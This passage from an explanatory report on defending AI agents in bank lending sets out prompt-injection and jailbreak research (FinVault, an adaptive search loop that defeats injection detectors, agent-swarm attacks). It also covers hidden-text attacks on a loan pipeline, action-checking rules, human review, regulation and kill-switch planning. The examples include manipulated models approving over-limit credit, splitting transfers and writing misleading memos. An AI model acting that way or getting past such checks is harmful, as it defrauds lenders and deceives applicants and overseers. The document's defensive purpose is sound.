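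The scenarios contain 107 vulnerabilities, such as approving a loan above the limit or splitting a transfer to avoid a reporting threshold. Yang and colleagues attacked each one in eight ways, making 856 attacks, and added 107 benign requests to measure false alarms. They tested ten models without any extra defence:

| Model | Attacks that succeeded | Vulnerabilities that at least one attack exploited |
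|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | 50.0% | 86.0% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 42.3% | 81.3% |
| GPT-4o | 37.6% | 71.0% |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 35.6% | 76.6% |
| GPT-5-Mini | 27.1% | 57.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 23.6% | 55.1% |
| Gemini-Flash-Preview | 23.6% | 53.3% |
| GLM-4.7 | 16.5% | 41.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 7.4% | 20.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 6.7% | 26.2% |

The last column matters more when an attacker can try several techniques. Claude Haiku 4.5 resisted 93% of attacks, but at least one of the eight techniques worked on about a quarter of its vulnerabilities.

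All 856 attacks in FinVault came from the user, not from a document or news story. FinVault classes 214 of them as prompt injections, but these are direct, such as a fake system notice or tool setting. Another 428 are jailbreaks, and the remaining 214 rely on impersonating someone in authority or on emotional pressure. In one successful attack, the user claimed to be testing the system and asked the agent to split a transfer of 1 million into ten parts. FinVault is therefore good evidence about dishonest users of an agent, but it doesn't measure the risk from instructions hidden in an applicant's PDF.

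The models also date from 2025 or earlier. All ten did better than their own average in the scenarios labelled credit and lending, but this is weak evidence that they would do better at a lender, because that group includes an insurance-claim review and an investment adviser, while mortgage lending is in another group.

Yang and colleagues also tested three guard models, which classify a conversation as safe or unsafe.

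| Guard model | Attacks detected | Benign requests flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | 61.1% | 29.9% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 37.4% | 43.9% |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard | 22.1% | 12.1% |

Llama Guard 3 flagged benign requests more often than attacks, so a flag was, if anything, weak evidence that a request was benign. Both Llama Guard models screened for general harms such as crime and privacy violations, which may partly explain their poor results. GPT-OSS-Safeguard used a policy written around six financial risks but still missed more than three quarters of the attacks. None of the three is a specialised injection detector like PromptGuard, so the results are mainly evidence against relying on a general safety filter in a bank.

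### When attackers adapt

Most of these tests used attacks that the researchers had written in advance. A real attacker can study a defence and keep trying. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, did this to 12 published defences against injections and jailbreaks. For most of the injection defences, they used an automated search:

1. A language model writes several versions of an injection.
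2. Software tries each version on the defended system and records the response, including the detector's score.
3. The software keeps the most promising versions, and the model writes variations on them.

The search could make up to 800 attempts per scenario but usually needed far fewer. These were the results for detectors that protected an agent running on Gemini 2.5 Pro:

| Detector | Success of a fixed attack | Success of the search | Median attempts when it succeeded | Tasks completed without an attack |
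|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 74.2% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 21 | 72.2% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 22 | 58.8% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 30 | 39.2% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 | 39.2% |

PIGuard stopped the fixed attack completely but not the search, and the agent completed only about half as many ordinary tasks when using PIGuard. StruQ, the training method that had cut injections to under 2% in an earlier test, failed in every case that Nasr and colleagues tried. More than 500 people also competed to break the defences by hand, and between them they defeated every challenge.

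Many successful injections looked like ordinary business text. One that got past the Protect AI detector resembled a note about a company's policy on calendar changes. A detector can't verify that such a policy exists, so it can't block the note without also blocking many genuine ones. DataFilter has the same weakness. When Wang and colleagues tested it against this kind of search, 83% of attacks succeeded, often because they were worded as a necessary step in the user's task.

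These results probably overstate what a loan applicant could do on the first attempt. The search needs dozens of attempts and feedback on each, whereas an applicant might submit one PDF and hear nothing for a week. The bank can limit an attacker's chances to learn by restricting resubmissions and not revealing which passage raised an alarm. But an attacker can download some of these detectors and test attacks privately, so a bank that uses a public detector unchanged loses much of this protection. The study also left out AgentDojo's banking tasks, which the researchers considered less realistic.

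#### Replies in 2026

Later work mostly supports the warning. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compared fixed and adaptive attacks on several defences for a small model. The highest success rate against each defence averaged 21.7% with fixed attacks and 41.8% with adaptive ones. The adaptive attacks covered only 40 cases, chosen because they were vulnerable, so 41.8% isn't a typical rate. In Ma and colleagues' AutoDojo tests, five defences nearly eliminated fixed attacks on GPT-4o-mini. Rewritten attacks regained some success against all of them except Progent, which restricts the agent's actions instead of judging the text.

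Developers of new filters now often report their own adaptive tests. *MINE* (November 2026) describes a filter that removes suspicious passages without special training. An attacker who knew exactly how it worked succeeded 4.8% of the time on one set of documents and 23.2% on a longer version. The filter's developers designed that attack, and a determined outsider might find a better one. The higher success rate on the longer version is also a concern for banks, since company accounts can be long.

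*Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) reports that models themselves have become more resistant to prompt injection. The attacker was a group of 16 AI agents that shared notes and could make 320 attempts in each of 100 scenarios. The goal was to trigger a harmless but irrelevant tool call, such as recording someone's blood pressure while the user was booking a tutor. This tests whether a model follows planted instructions, separately from whether it detects harm.

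Google's Gemini 4 Argon resisted in 66% of the scenarios. The six other models, three older Gemini models and three open-weight ones, resisted in 1% to 10%. Results also depended on the attacking model. In the first 150 attempts, three weaker Gemini models never fooled Gemini 4 Argon, while a copy of Gemini 4 Argon fooled it in 13% of scenarios. A bank's defences could therefore weaken as attackers get better models, even if the bank's own systems don't change.

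Kurakin and colleagues switched off Google's separate injection defences for these tests. In a smaller test with those defences on, another version of the attack succeeded in 6 of 80 AgentDojo scenarios against Gemini 3.6 Flash in at most 25 attempts. The two tests are too different to show how much the extra defences helped. The researchers recommend several layers of defence instead of relying on the model's training alone.

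### Ten malicious documents in a million

Even without adaptive attackers, a detector can raise more false alarms than staff can review. Suppose a bank receives a million documents a year, ten of them malicious, and its detector catches 90% of the malicious documents but wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. Staff would have to review about 10,000 false alarms a year to find about nine malicious documents.

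| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 10 malicious documents | 9 | 1 |
| 999,990 honest documents | About 10,000 | About 990,000 |

Only 9 of roughly 10,009 alarms are real, or about one in 1,100. If each alarm takes ten minutes to review, reviewing them all takes nearly 1,700 hours a year, about one person's full-time job. That person may go weeks without finding a real attack and could easily start dismissing alarms out of habit.

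Nobody knows what share of the documents in banks' mail is malicious. In a web survey, Khodayari and colleagues found injections on about eight pages per million, close to the rate in this example. Many of those injections, however, were attempts to keep AI crawlers away.

The detector is still worth running if the harm it prevents exceeds the cost of the alarms:

attacks caught × average harm prevented > alarms × cost per alarm

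At £5 per review, the alarms cost about £50,000 a year, or £5,600 for each attack caught. If isolation limits the loss from one attack to £20,000, and each attack caught would have caused that full loss, the detector saves more than it costs. A less accurate detector would cost more than it saves. At the rates Llama Guard 4 achieved in FinVault, the bank would catch six attacks and review about 299,000 false alarms, at a cost of roughly £245,000 per attack caught. Those rates come from typed requests and may not apply to documents, but they illustrate how quickly false alarms dominate the cost.

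Adaptive attackers raise the cost per attack caught because the detector catches fewer attacks while the false alarms continue. If the detection rate falls from 90% to 10%, that cost rises from £5,600 to £50,000.

The bank can get fewer false alarms for each attack caught by running the detector only where an attack would matter most. Suppose 20,000 of the million documents support requests for a higher credit limit, and these include eight of the ten malicious documents. The detector would then catch about seven attacks and raise 200 false alarms, at a cost of about £144 per attack caught. The other two malicious documents would get through unexamined, so this works only if they can't do much damage.

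The pipeline could also process a flagged PDF without sending it for review, using only the number and fixed-choice fields and leaving out the directors' comments. An honest applicant's memo would lose a paragraph, but the decision wouldn't have to wait for a review, so the bank could tolerate far more false alarms. The bank could also search the flagged documents for repeated wording, since the same odd sentence in accounts from six unrelated companies deserves a person's attention even if each alarm alone does not.

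Before relying on these calculations, the bank has to measure the false-alarm rate on its own documents. FinVault's 107 benign requests are too few to confirm a rate of 1%, because that rate would produce only about one false alarm. Estimating such a rate to within 0.2 percentage points takes about 9,500 benign documents, which a large lender should already have in its files.

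## Checking what the model proposes before the bank acts

If a hidden line gets past every check on the incoming PDF, the bank may still be able to stop it at step 5 of the loan pipeline. There, the bank can treat the model's request, such as "raise customer 4471's limit by £20,000", as a proposal and have conventional software test it against fixed rules before carrying it out. The software compares numbers and doesn't use the memo's text, so persuasive wording can't change how it applies the rules.

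In July 2026, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, and financial firms published SAFR (Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime), a framework based on this principle. Its checkpoints verify and record each action an agent proposes before the action takes effect. According to Bernama's *Singapore Unveils Safeguards Framework For AI Agents In Finance*, firms have tested it in areas including payments, treasury operations and wealth management. WongPartnership's *MAS publishes industry white paper on safeguards for AI agents* notes that SAFR also covers when to bring in a person. Banks do not have to adopt it, because it is a proposal and not regulatory guidance (Baker McKenzie's *Singapore MAS publishes agentic AI safeguards for financial institutions* (2026)).

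### Three rules for raising a credit limit

For the loan pipeline, the bank might set three rules:

1. Increases for one company can't total more than £20,000 in any 12 months.
2. The company's available cash must be at least 1.25 times its repayments, using the bank's own estimate from payments through the company's account.
3. A second credit officer, who hasn't worked on the application, must phone the company and approve the increase.

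Each rule stops an attack that the other two might let through.

| Attack | Result |
|---|---|
| A hidden line in a healthy company's accounts asks for £2 million | Rule 1 blocks it |
| A company with £0.9 million available and repayments of £0.8 million claims to have £1.2 million | Rule 2 blocks it, because the real ratio is about 1.1 |
| A thief in control of a healthy company's mailbox sends its genuine accounts and asks for £20,000 | Rule 3 blocks it, because the company tells the officer it never applied |
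| A company plants a news story that its main customer has renewed its contract, and asks for £20,000 | It satisfies all three rules |

The last attack is the packaging company's false story about its contract with the food company. The packaging company does have £1.2 million available this year, so its ratio is 1.5. When the second officer phones, the company truthfully confirms that it applied. The false claim is about next year's income, which none of the rules covers. The bank could add a fourth rule requiring someone to confirm the contract with any customer that provides more than half of a company's revenue. This would stop the attack, but only if someone at the bank thought of the rule first. Until then, the first rule limits the loss to £20,000.

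Small details can decide whether such rules work. The first rule covers a 12-month total because a limit on each request would let a manipulated model submit ten requests for £20,000 each. An attacker in the FinVault tests similarly got an agent to split a large transfer. The second rule uses the bank's own estimate because the model's figure may come from the attacker.

The lending database also has to reject any change that hasn't passed the rules. Otherwise, a forgotten script with its own connection to the database would bypass all three.

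The bank must also decide what happens after a refusal. An agent that hasn't been manipulated works better if the software returns the reason a request failed, but a manipulated agent could use that reason to find the largest amount that will pass. Sending refused requests to a person instead avoids this, but takes some staff time. The rules will also refuse some honest companies. For example, a company that keeps its main account at another bank would fail the second rule even if it were financially healthy.

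### What an approver can catch

The third rule relies on the officer, who can judge only what the approval screen shows. If the screen shows just the credit memo, the officer is relying on the model's description of its own proposal. A model that has followed the white text will describe the company as low-risk and may leave out its debts. It might even write that the figures match the bank's records when nobody has compared them. Reading the memo more carefully wouldn't help much, because the evidence of the attack is in the PDF.

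Conventional software should therefore build the screen from the request and from sources the model can't alter. The officer would see the customer's name and number, the old and new limits, and the bank's cash estimate beside the applicant's figure, with an image of the page the figure came from. The memo could appear below, labelled as the model's draft. The approval should cover only the exact request on the screen, so any later change to the amount needs a new approval. The Association of Banks in Singapore's *Handbook on Generative AI Guardrails in Banking* (2025) recommends part of this, advising banks to show links to the source material next to AI-generated answers.

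A high volume of proposals weakens the check even when the screen is good. If an officer receives 60 proposals in a seven-hour day, there are seven minutes for each. If a proper check with a phone call takes 20 minutes, the officer can complete only 21. If one proposal in 1,000 is malicious, one arrives about every 17 working days, so approving can become a habit, just as dismissing a detector's false alarms can.

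Automation bias and decision fatigue make this worse. Automation bias leads people to accept a machine's suggestion without enough checking, and decision fatigue weakens their judgement after many decisions in a row. In its draft guidelines of November 2025, MAS expected banks to allow for both when designing human oversight, according to Mondaq's *Navigating AI risk management in financial institutions in Singapore*.

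It is harder to say how much protection human review still provides. The Singapore handbook advises banks to set criteria for reviewers and train them, but its controls on human review don't include a figure for the share of bad outputs that reviewers catch. A bank can estimate this share by adding invented bad proposals to the queue, provided the software discards any that an officer approves. If officers catch 40 out of 50, the true rate is probably between 67% and 89%. The exercise also gives officers more practice at spotting bad proposals.

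A second approver, like a second model, helps most when their mistakes differ from the first's, but officers who rely on the same memo will tend to miss the same things. With the planted news story, both would read that the contract had been renewed. The second officer adds more by doing a different check, such as phoning the food company while the first officer studies the accounts.

The bank can also save officers' time by running the automatic rules first, so that nobody spends 20 minutes on a request that breaks the £20,000 limit. Reviewing only a random sample takes even less time, and the handbook allows it where the risk is low. But sampling suits credit limits poorly, because if officers review 5% of increases, any particular bad one has a 95% chance of going unreviewed.

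### A customer-identity system in use

In *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality*, Guda, Kalaga and Vishnu (2026) describe controls of this kind in agents they deployed for a US consumer credit product. The agents carry out "know your customer" checks, which establish who an applicant is. The evidence is their own account of one system. They don't name the institution, its records are confidential, and they report no attack success rate.

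The previous process combined automatic rules with human reviewers. It handled around 100 cases a day and took a median of two to three days per case. The new system works as follows:

1. Software extracts the necessary fields from the applicant's documents and removes personal details or replaces them with tokens. The model runs on an outside supplier's service and never receives the documents themselves.
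2. A coordinating agent runs four others in a fixed order. They verify identity documents, fetch credit-bureau data, check which policy on bank transfers applies, and decide whether the applicant needs extra identity checks.
3. The agents call their tools through a single layer of software, using MCP. This layer is where the institution enforces its policies and logs each call under the case number.
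4. The coordinating agent recommends that the institution pass, refer or reject the applicant, and gives its reasons. People review the referred cases.

#### Five rules for every case

From this experience, Guda and colleagues derived five "control invariants", meaning conditions that must hold in every case, whatever attack is under way.

| Invariant | What it requires | Equivalent in the loan pipeline |
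|---|---|---|
| C1. Case-bound continuity | Every tool call, policy lookup, model call and decision carries the same case number | Every record about application 88 carries that number |
| C2. Least-privilege tool access | An agent can use only the tools that its task requires | The model that reads the accounts can't change a limit |
| C3. Current-policy grounding | Decisions use the policy version that is approved and in force | The pipeline applies the ratio of 1.25, not the old 1.1 |
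| C4. Inference-boundary redaction | No raw documents or personal details reach the model | The model receives the cash figure without the PDF |
| C5. Decision-evidence reconstruction | The case number is enough to recover the full basis of a decision | An auditor can find out why application 88 succeeded |

The second invariant came from the institution's access reviews, where it found that its agents had started out with accounts whose permissions went far beyond their tasks. Nobody had misused these permissions, but the institution couldn't show an auditor that an agent had been unable to act outside its job.

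Guda and colleagues also wrote model algorithms for enforcing the invariants. Before each tool call, software checks whether the agent may use the tool, whether the data may go where the call would send them, and whether the policy behind the call is approved and current. It logs the request before running the tool and the result afterwards. Once the agents reach a decision, the software tries to rebuild the evidence from the log. If anything is missing, the decision doesn't take effect and the case goes to a person.

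Guda and colleagues prove that this final check passes a case exactly when all five invariants hold. The proof assumes that every tool call and model call goes through the checks, that the log records every relevant field and nobody can alter it, and that the permissions, policy labels and detection of personal details are correct. The algorithm tests the invariants more or less one by one, so the difficult part for a bank is making these assumptions true. Guda and colleagues think the most likely failure in practice is a tool call that bypasses the checks.

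The proof also doesn't establish that the records' contents are true. A case can have a complete log and still end in the wrong decision, for example if an attacker puts a misleading value in one of the extracted fields. Guda and colleagues suggest an audit that compares the factors behind each decision with those the policy calls for. In the loan pipeline, this would expose an increase that went through at a ratio of 1.1, but not one based on a false cash figure of £1.2 million, because a ratio of 1.5 is consistent with the policy. They acknowledge that the audit would miss injections of this second kind.

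#### What the system achieved

About four in five cases went through on the same day without a human reviewer. The rest waited for human review and finished within a week. The automatic part was limited by how many requests the outside data services would accept, so it could handle more cases without the institution hiring more reviewers.

Record-keeping improved too. The earlier human reviewers had worked across several systems and left unstructured notes, so the institution could reconstruct the reasons for only some decisions. In later internal reviews, the agents' structured records met the requirements for documenting refusals. Human approval can therefore leave a worse record than software does, unless the bank requires reviewers to note what they checked.

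The speed comparison is less exact than it looks, because a case in the new review queue can take up to a week, longer than the old median for all cases. The paper also doesn't report how often the automatic decisions were right, so its figures show that the system was fast and traceable but not that it was accurate.

#### Three negative results

The most serious failure involved an outdated policy. The compliance team had dropped the extra identity check for applicants above a certain credit score. An automatic feed delivered the new document, but a person had to approve it before it could enter the retrieval store. Meanwhile, the agent kept retrieving the old version and requiring the extra check from people who no longer needed it. Internal auditors found the problem, which the system's own monitoring had missed.

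No attacker was involved, and the agent followed its documents. The third invariant might not have helped, because the old version was still the latest approved one. Guda and colleagues propose treating a new version awaiting approval as a warning, and sending the affected cases to a person until someone approves that version. Their account of the cause isn't entirely consistent. In one place they blame the delay on the approval step, but in another they say the institution introduced the controls on its policy store, including that step, to remedy this failure.

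The second result was that the logs couldn't be tied to decisions. The tools recorded each call without the case number, so an auditor starting from a refused applicant couldn't reliably find the documents and checks behind the refusal. The institution solved this by requiring a case number in every call, but the tools had no place for one, so developers had to change, retest and revalidate each tool. Guda and colleagues conclude that firms need to design for auditing before they build their tools, because adding more logging later isn't enough.

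Third, about one in nine applicants could not use the system. Secure login required both a mobile number and an email address, and these applicants had only one, usually because they had lost access to an old email account. The institution considered a separate route for them but decided the product couldn't support the cost.

Those applicants never became cases, so the four-in-five figure excludes them. If both fractions are right, the system handled about 71% of all applicants automatically (8/9 × 4/5). A bank that judges a control only by the cases that reach it could overlook the customers it turns away at the start.

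### Why an undetected injection can break US credit law

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require US lenders to give people they refuse credit a notice with specific reasons. As Guda and colleagues quote the regulation, the reasons must "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored by a creditor".

Suppose a US lender uses a similar pipeline for personal loans. Someone with a grudge against an applicant publishes a web page about the applicant that contains a hidden instruction to recommend refusal. The model follows the instruction and gives the applicant's short credit history as the reason, since it can usually find a plausible one. The lender refuses the loan and sends a letter with that reason. The letter is inaccurate because the hidden instruction caused the refusal, not the credit history.

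At a firm without such duties, the injection would be only a security incident to contain. The lender in this example has also sent a false notice, even if nothing was stolen and the applicant suffers no further harm. It can't correct the notice until it discovers the injection, so in addition to blocking most attacks, it needs records that show afterwards what influenced each decision. The fifth invariant is meant to provide those records.

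This is Guda and colleagues' interpretation of the law, and they cite no case of a regulator or court applying it to a prompt injection. It seems sound for refusals, but it is less relevant to the white text in the loan pipeline, because an applicant who gets a loan by deceiving the model doesn't receive a refusal notice.

In 2023, the US consumer credit regulator said that lenders using AI couldn't rely on a standard checklist of reasons for denying credit unless the reasons were accurate for the applicant. It withdrew that statement in May 2025, but the underlying requirement in Regulation B remains, and amendments in 2026 didn't change it. From December 2, 2027, the EU's AI Act will require systems that assess people's creditworthiness to log events automatically, and firms that use them to keep the logs for at least six months.

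### Two meanings of validation

Banks already use "model validation" to mean a review of whether a model works as intended, done by experts independent enough to criticise it. This review usually takes place before the bank first uses the model, and monitoring continues afterwards. The three rules at step 5 are validation in a different sense, because they check one proposed action at a time.

The bank needs both a review of the model and a check on each request. A review might establish that 98% of the model's memos are sound, but it can't identify which 200 of the next 10,000 will be wrong. A check on each request can stop some of those 200, but it may never reveal that the model has gradually become harsher on one industry, because every request still satisfies the rules.

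The main US guidance on such reviews is the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), known as SR 26-2. The Federal Reserve issued it on April 17, 2026 with two other bank regulators, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation. It replaces guidance from 2011 and is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The regulators describe three parts of a validation:

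- Reviewers assess conceptual soundness by examining the model's design, assumptions, data and early tests.
- Outcomes analysis compares the model's results with what happened later, such as whether borrowers repaid.
- Ongoing monitoring tests whether the model still works as products, customers and markets change.

In a footnote, the regulators exclude generative and agentic AI models from the guidance, calling them "novel and rapidly evolving", and leave each bank to decide on suitable controls through its general risk management. The OCC repeated the exclusion in its own announcement.

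The guidance also excludes simple arithmetic and fixed-rule software that has no statistical, economic or financial theory behind it. For a US bank with a system like the loan pipeline, the language model at step 4, which is the part an attacker can most easily deceive, therefore falls outside SR 26-2, and so does the £20,000 limit at step 5. The second rule might be covered, because estimating a company's available cash from its payments could count as a model. An older statistical model that scored the company's credit would be covered.

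The exclusion matters less than it may seem, because SR 26-2 isn't binding even on the models it covers. The regulators say they won't criticise a bank merely for departing from it, though they may still act against unsafe practices or breaches of the law. They also say they will ask for public comments on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI, according to KPMG's *Model risk management revised interagency guidance* (2026). That request was still at the planning stage on July 9, when CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) appeared.

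### Singapore includes generative AI

By contrast, MAS's Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management apply to all financial institutions and all forms of AI. MAS issued the final version on October 7, 2026, after a consultation from November 2025 to January 2026, according to The Business Times' *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector*.

The amount of checking depends on the risk. A basic policy, such as a ban on entering client information, is enough for drafting emails or summarising internal meetings. MAS expects closer scrutiny and stronger controls for AI that helps decide on credit, according to The Straits Times' *Financial institutions must remain accountable for use of third-party AI tools*. Banks also have to keep an inventory of their AI systems that includes each one's approved uses and the people accountable for it. They remain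 responsible for AI they buy from others.

The guidelines take effect in two stages. Banks in Singapore should have their oversight, inventories and risk assessments ready by October 2027. The expectations on testing, monitoring and human control, which are closest to the checks at step 5, follow a year later, nearly two years from now. Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management* also records this later date. MAS plans to consult in 2027 on whether agents need further guidance, so the guidance on agents may still change.

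#### The banking association's checks

The handbook from the Association of Banks in Singapore is more specific. The association published it on March 24, 2026, according to Rajah & Tann Asia's *Best Practices for AI Governance and Risk Management*, although its cover is dated May 2025. Ten banks, including DBS, HSBC and JPMorgan Chase, contributed to it, drawing on more than 30 of their own uses of generative AI. Following the handbook is voluntary.

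Several of its controls apply to the loan pipeline's memo:

| Control | What the association recommends | How an attack could pass |
|---|---|---|
| 2.3 Output verification | The same model or a second one screens each answer before the user sees it | The checking model follows the same hidden instruction |
| 2.4 Relevancy check | Software measures how similar the answer is to its sources and flags anything unrelated | The false claim comes from one of the sources |
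| 7.1 Human review | An employee reviews a random sample or every output, depending on risk | The sample misses it, or the employee relies on the memo |
| 7.2 Expert validation | For high-risk models, trained experts check outputs against set criteria and record what they did | The criteria don't cover the claim |
| 7.3 Escalation | Staff refer doubtful outputs to a higher level of review | Nobody doubts the output |

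The relevancy check works against a model that invents statements with no basis in its documents, but it is weak against hidden text. If the memo repeats the claim, hidden in white text in the PDF, that the company is low-risk, the software will find that claim in the source and may give the memo a high score.

The handbook deals mainly with made-up output and unintentional errors. It comes from a data management committee, which left cybersecurity and supplier risk to other committees. The handbook does list prompt injection among the techniques testers should try before a system goes live. It also recommends testing whether a summary stays accurate when users phrase their requests in leading ways.

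The handbook treats document extraction as high-risk when it affects underwriting or identity checks. In very high-risk cases, it suggests that banks consider requiring a person to check all the extracted data and confirm that they are true. To check the false £1.2 million, that person would have to compare it with the company's bank payments, as the second rule does, because the PDF would show only that the model had copied the number correctly.

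The US and Singaporean documents differ in what they cover and how far they have got:

| Document | Status in early December 2026 | Generative AI | Checks on individual outputs or actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| SR 26-2 | Issued in April 2026, not binding | Excluded | None for generative AI |
| MAS guidelines | Final, with stages in October 2027 and October 2028 | Included | Human oversight, in proportion to risk |
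| Singapore handbook | Published in March 2026, voluntary | Its only subject | Output verification, comparison with sources, human review |
| SAFR | Proposed in July 2026, voluntary | Covers AI agents | Software verifies and records each action before it takes effect |

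## Bypass arrangements: keeping the bank running without the AI component

The rules at step 5 can refuse bad requests one at a time, but they can't make a model trustworthy again once attackers know how to deceive it. Suppose the bank finds the same hidden sentence in the accounts of six unrelated companies, and the pipeline has raised the credit limits of all six. The bank will probably want the model out of the process that morning, but other companies will still be applying for loans. A bypass arrangement is a prepared way to take an AI component out of a process and keep the process running without it. ("Bypass" here means the bank's own route around the component, not an attacker's route around a control.)

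A bypass arrangement does more than a kill switch, and it differs from a rollback or a change of provider:

| Measure | What it does | What happens to the next loan application |
|---|---|---|
| Kill switch | Stops the component | It waits |
| Rollback | Returns a model, document store or database to an earlier state | The earlier version processes it, with any weakness that version had |
| Switching provider | Moves the work to another company's model | The new model processes it, once the bank has connected and tested it |
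| Bypass arrangement | Removes the component and sends its work another way | A credit officer or a set of fixed rules decides it |

Rollback works well against a recent change, such as an altered software package. It does not help against the hidden sentence if the restored model would follow that sentence too. A kill switch used alone can cause a new problem. In American Banker's *72% of banks lack AI model 'kill switches,' failure reporting*, Sultan Meghji, a former chief innovation officer of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, warns that pulling an AI system offline mid-task, with no fallback, is itself an operational incident.

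### From the alarm to the restart

The bank first needs a trigger for the bypass and someone with the authority to act on it. Its plan might let the duty manager in the lending department stop the pipeline if an injection has changed a credit limit, or if the rules at step 5 reject more than 20 requests in an hour. The manager shouldn't have to convene a committee, because software can do a lot of damage in the time that takes. In 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital accidentally reactivated an old program and lost $440 million within 45 minutes. Corporate Compliance Insights advises banks to decide who has this authority before an incident.

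Shutting the system down isn't always the best first step. Meghji recommends slowing it down, then restricting it, then requiring human approval, and only then stopping it. In the loan pipeline, the bank could switch off the tool that changes credit limits and let the model keep drafting memos while staff investigate.

If the manager orders a full stop, staff disconnect the model from the lending database, the document store and the mail system. They should do this in the systems around the model, since telling the model to stop would rely on the component they no longer trust. An agent may also have started other programs that keep running without it. According to the Reuters story in the Hindustan Times, US banks are reviewing kill switches that would disconnect an agent and identify any processes it created. Staff also need to save the logs and the model's recent contexts before anyone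 wipes a server, because these are the evidence of what happened.

Disconnecting the pipeline leaves the passwords, keys and access tokens it could reach valid, so the bank also has to cancel all of them, as after the LiteLLM theft. It should check in advance that credit officers don't use the same ones, for example through a shared database account, or canceling them will lock out the people who are supposed to take over.

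When the bank shuts down the AI pipeline, some work will be unfinished. For example, limit increases may be waiting for approval and PDFs for extraction. The bank should hold the increases, without carrying them out or deleting them, until someone has compared each with the original application. It also has to lock the queue, because software may otherwise deliver everything in it as soon as the pipeline restarts. A malicious request from before the shutdown could then take effect after the bank thought the problem was over.

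New applications go to the manual or rule-based route. Officers read the company's accounts themselves, extract the figures and compare them with the payments through its bank account. Conventional software can decide the simplest cases, such as renewing an unchanged limit for a company with plenty of cash. Both routes should still apply the three rules in step 5, although staff will be tempted to relax them as the queue grows.

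Officers also have to review the decisions made since the last trusted point, the latest time at which the bank has good evidence that the pipeline was sound. This is usually well before the alarm. If the first of the six companies applied ten working days ago, the bank has at least ten days of decisions to review, and perhaps more, since it may not have found every company involved. The cap of 50 limit changes a day means officers have at most 500 increases to check for those ten days. If the bank's records link each decision to the documents used to make it, officers can start with the cases that contain the hidden sentence.

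Before restarting the model, the bank should know how the attack worked and what it has done to prevent another. It can run the six PDFs through the repaired pipeline on a test system, along with reworded versions, since a fix that blocks one wording may miss another. For a week or so, the model could then draft memos that officers don't see until they have made their own decisions. If the memos and decisions agree well enough, the bank can give the model a tenth of the applications and increase the share gradually. Someone other than the manager responsible for the backlog should approve the restart.

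### What a three-day shutdown costs

A larger lender might receive 2,000 applications a day. The model handles 1,600 and staff handle the other 400, though they could handle 500. If the bank shuts the model down, 1,500 applications a day go undecided, so a three-day shutdown leaves a backlog of 4,500.

After the restart, staff have their usual 400 applications and room for 100 more. If they must review the whole backlog by hand, clearing it takes 45 working days, or nine weeks. The general formula is:

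days to clear = d × (A − S) / (S + M − A)

Here d is the length of the shutdown in days, A the number of applications a day, S the number staff can handle and M the number the model handles. At this lender, the backlog from each day of shutdown takes 15 days to clear.

Small changes in staff capacity make a large difference, because extra staff both shrink the backlog and clear it faster:

| Applications staff can handle a day | Backlog after three days | Spare capacity after the restart | Working days to clear |
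|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 4,800 | 0 | It never clears |
| 450 | 4,650 | 50 | 93 |
| 500 | 4,500 | 100 | 45 |
| 600 | 4,200 | 200 | 21 |
| 800 | 3,600 | 400 | 9 |

A lender with only enough staff for normal business can't recover from even a one-day shutdown without extra help. Spare capacity looks like waste on ordinary days, so it is an obvious target for managers who want to cut costs. If an officer can decide ten applications a day, hiring ten more officers would cut the recovery from 45 days to 21.

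The table also shows the danger of letting manual skills lapse. An officer who has spent two years correcting the model's memos may be slow at finding the right figures in forty pages of accounts. If this reduces staff capacity by 10%, to 450, recovery takes 93 days, and with a 20% reduction the backlog never clears. The lender might not notice the decline, since staff would still be finishing their usual 400 applications.

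To prevent this, the lender could have staff decide 80 of the model's 1,600 daily applications without its help. That is within their spare capacity of 100 a day, keeps them in practice and shows how many applications they can actually handle. A full-day rehearsal would test the whole plan better, but it would leave a backlog of 1,500 applications that would take three weeks to clear.

The lender can also shorten the recovery without hiring anyone. If fixed rules could decide 700 simple applications a day during the shutdown, the backlog would be 2,400 and take 24 days to clear. Alternatively, staff could spend the shutdown on applications that the model never handles, leaving a backlog of those it can. If the lender trusts the repaired model with four fifths of that backlog, only 900 applications remain for staff, or nine days' work. Using the model this way is riskier after an attack than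 after an ordinary outage, because the waiting applications may contain the same hidden sentence.

None of these figures include the review of past decisions. In ten days the model would have handled 16,000 applications, which would take 160 days to review at 100 a day. The lender would have to use its records to narrow the search. If the records aren't good enough, it would have to either leave some bad loans undiscovered or make new applicants wait.

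### When the fallback has the same weakness

A reserve model from the same provider helps the lender if an update makes the main model unreliable, but not if the provider has an outage, closes the lender's account or withdraws its models from a country. FIN's *BoE suggests AI “kill switch” needed* (2026) reported in July that US action had recently cut the UK off from the most advanced Claude models. The reserve model may also follow the same hidden sentence that misled the main one.

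A second provider deals with some of these problems, unless both providers depend on the same cloud company or gateway. The European Union's DORA requires banks to consider this kind of dependence before they sign a contract for a service that supports a critical or important function, by assessing whether they would end up with several contracts with one provider or with closely connected ones. But if an injection works on most models, the bank needs a route with no language model in it.

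A manual route can fail too. Suppose an attacker has put the outdated 2023 lending policy back in the document store. The bank notices some odd approvals, blames the model and starts its bypass. Officers then look up the policy in the same store and apply the old ratio of 1.1 by hand. The bypass could even delay discovery of the attack, because people may be less suspicious of decisions that officers make.

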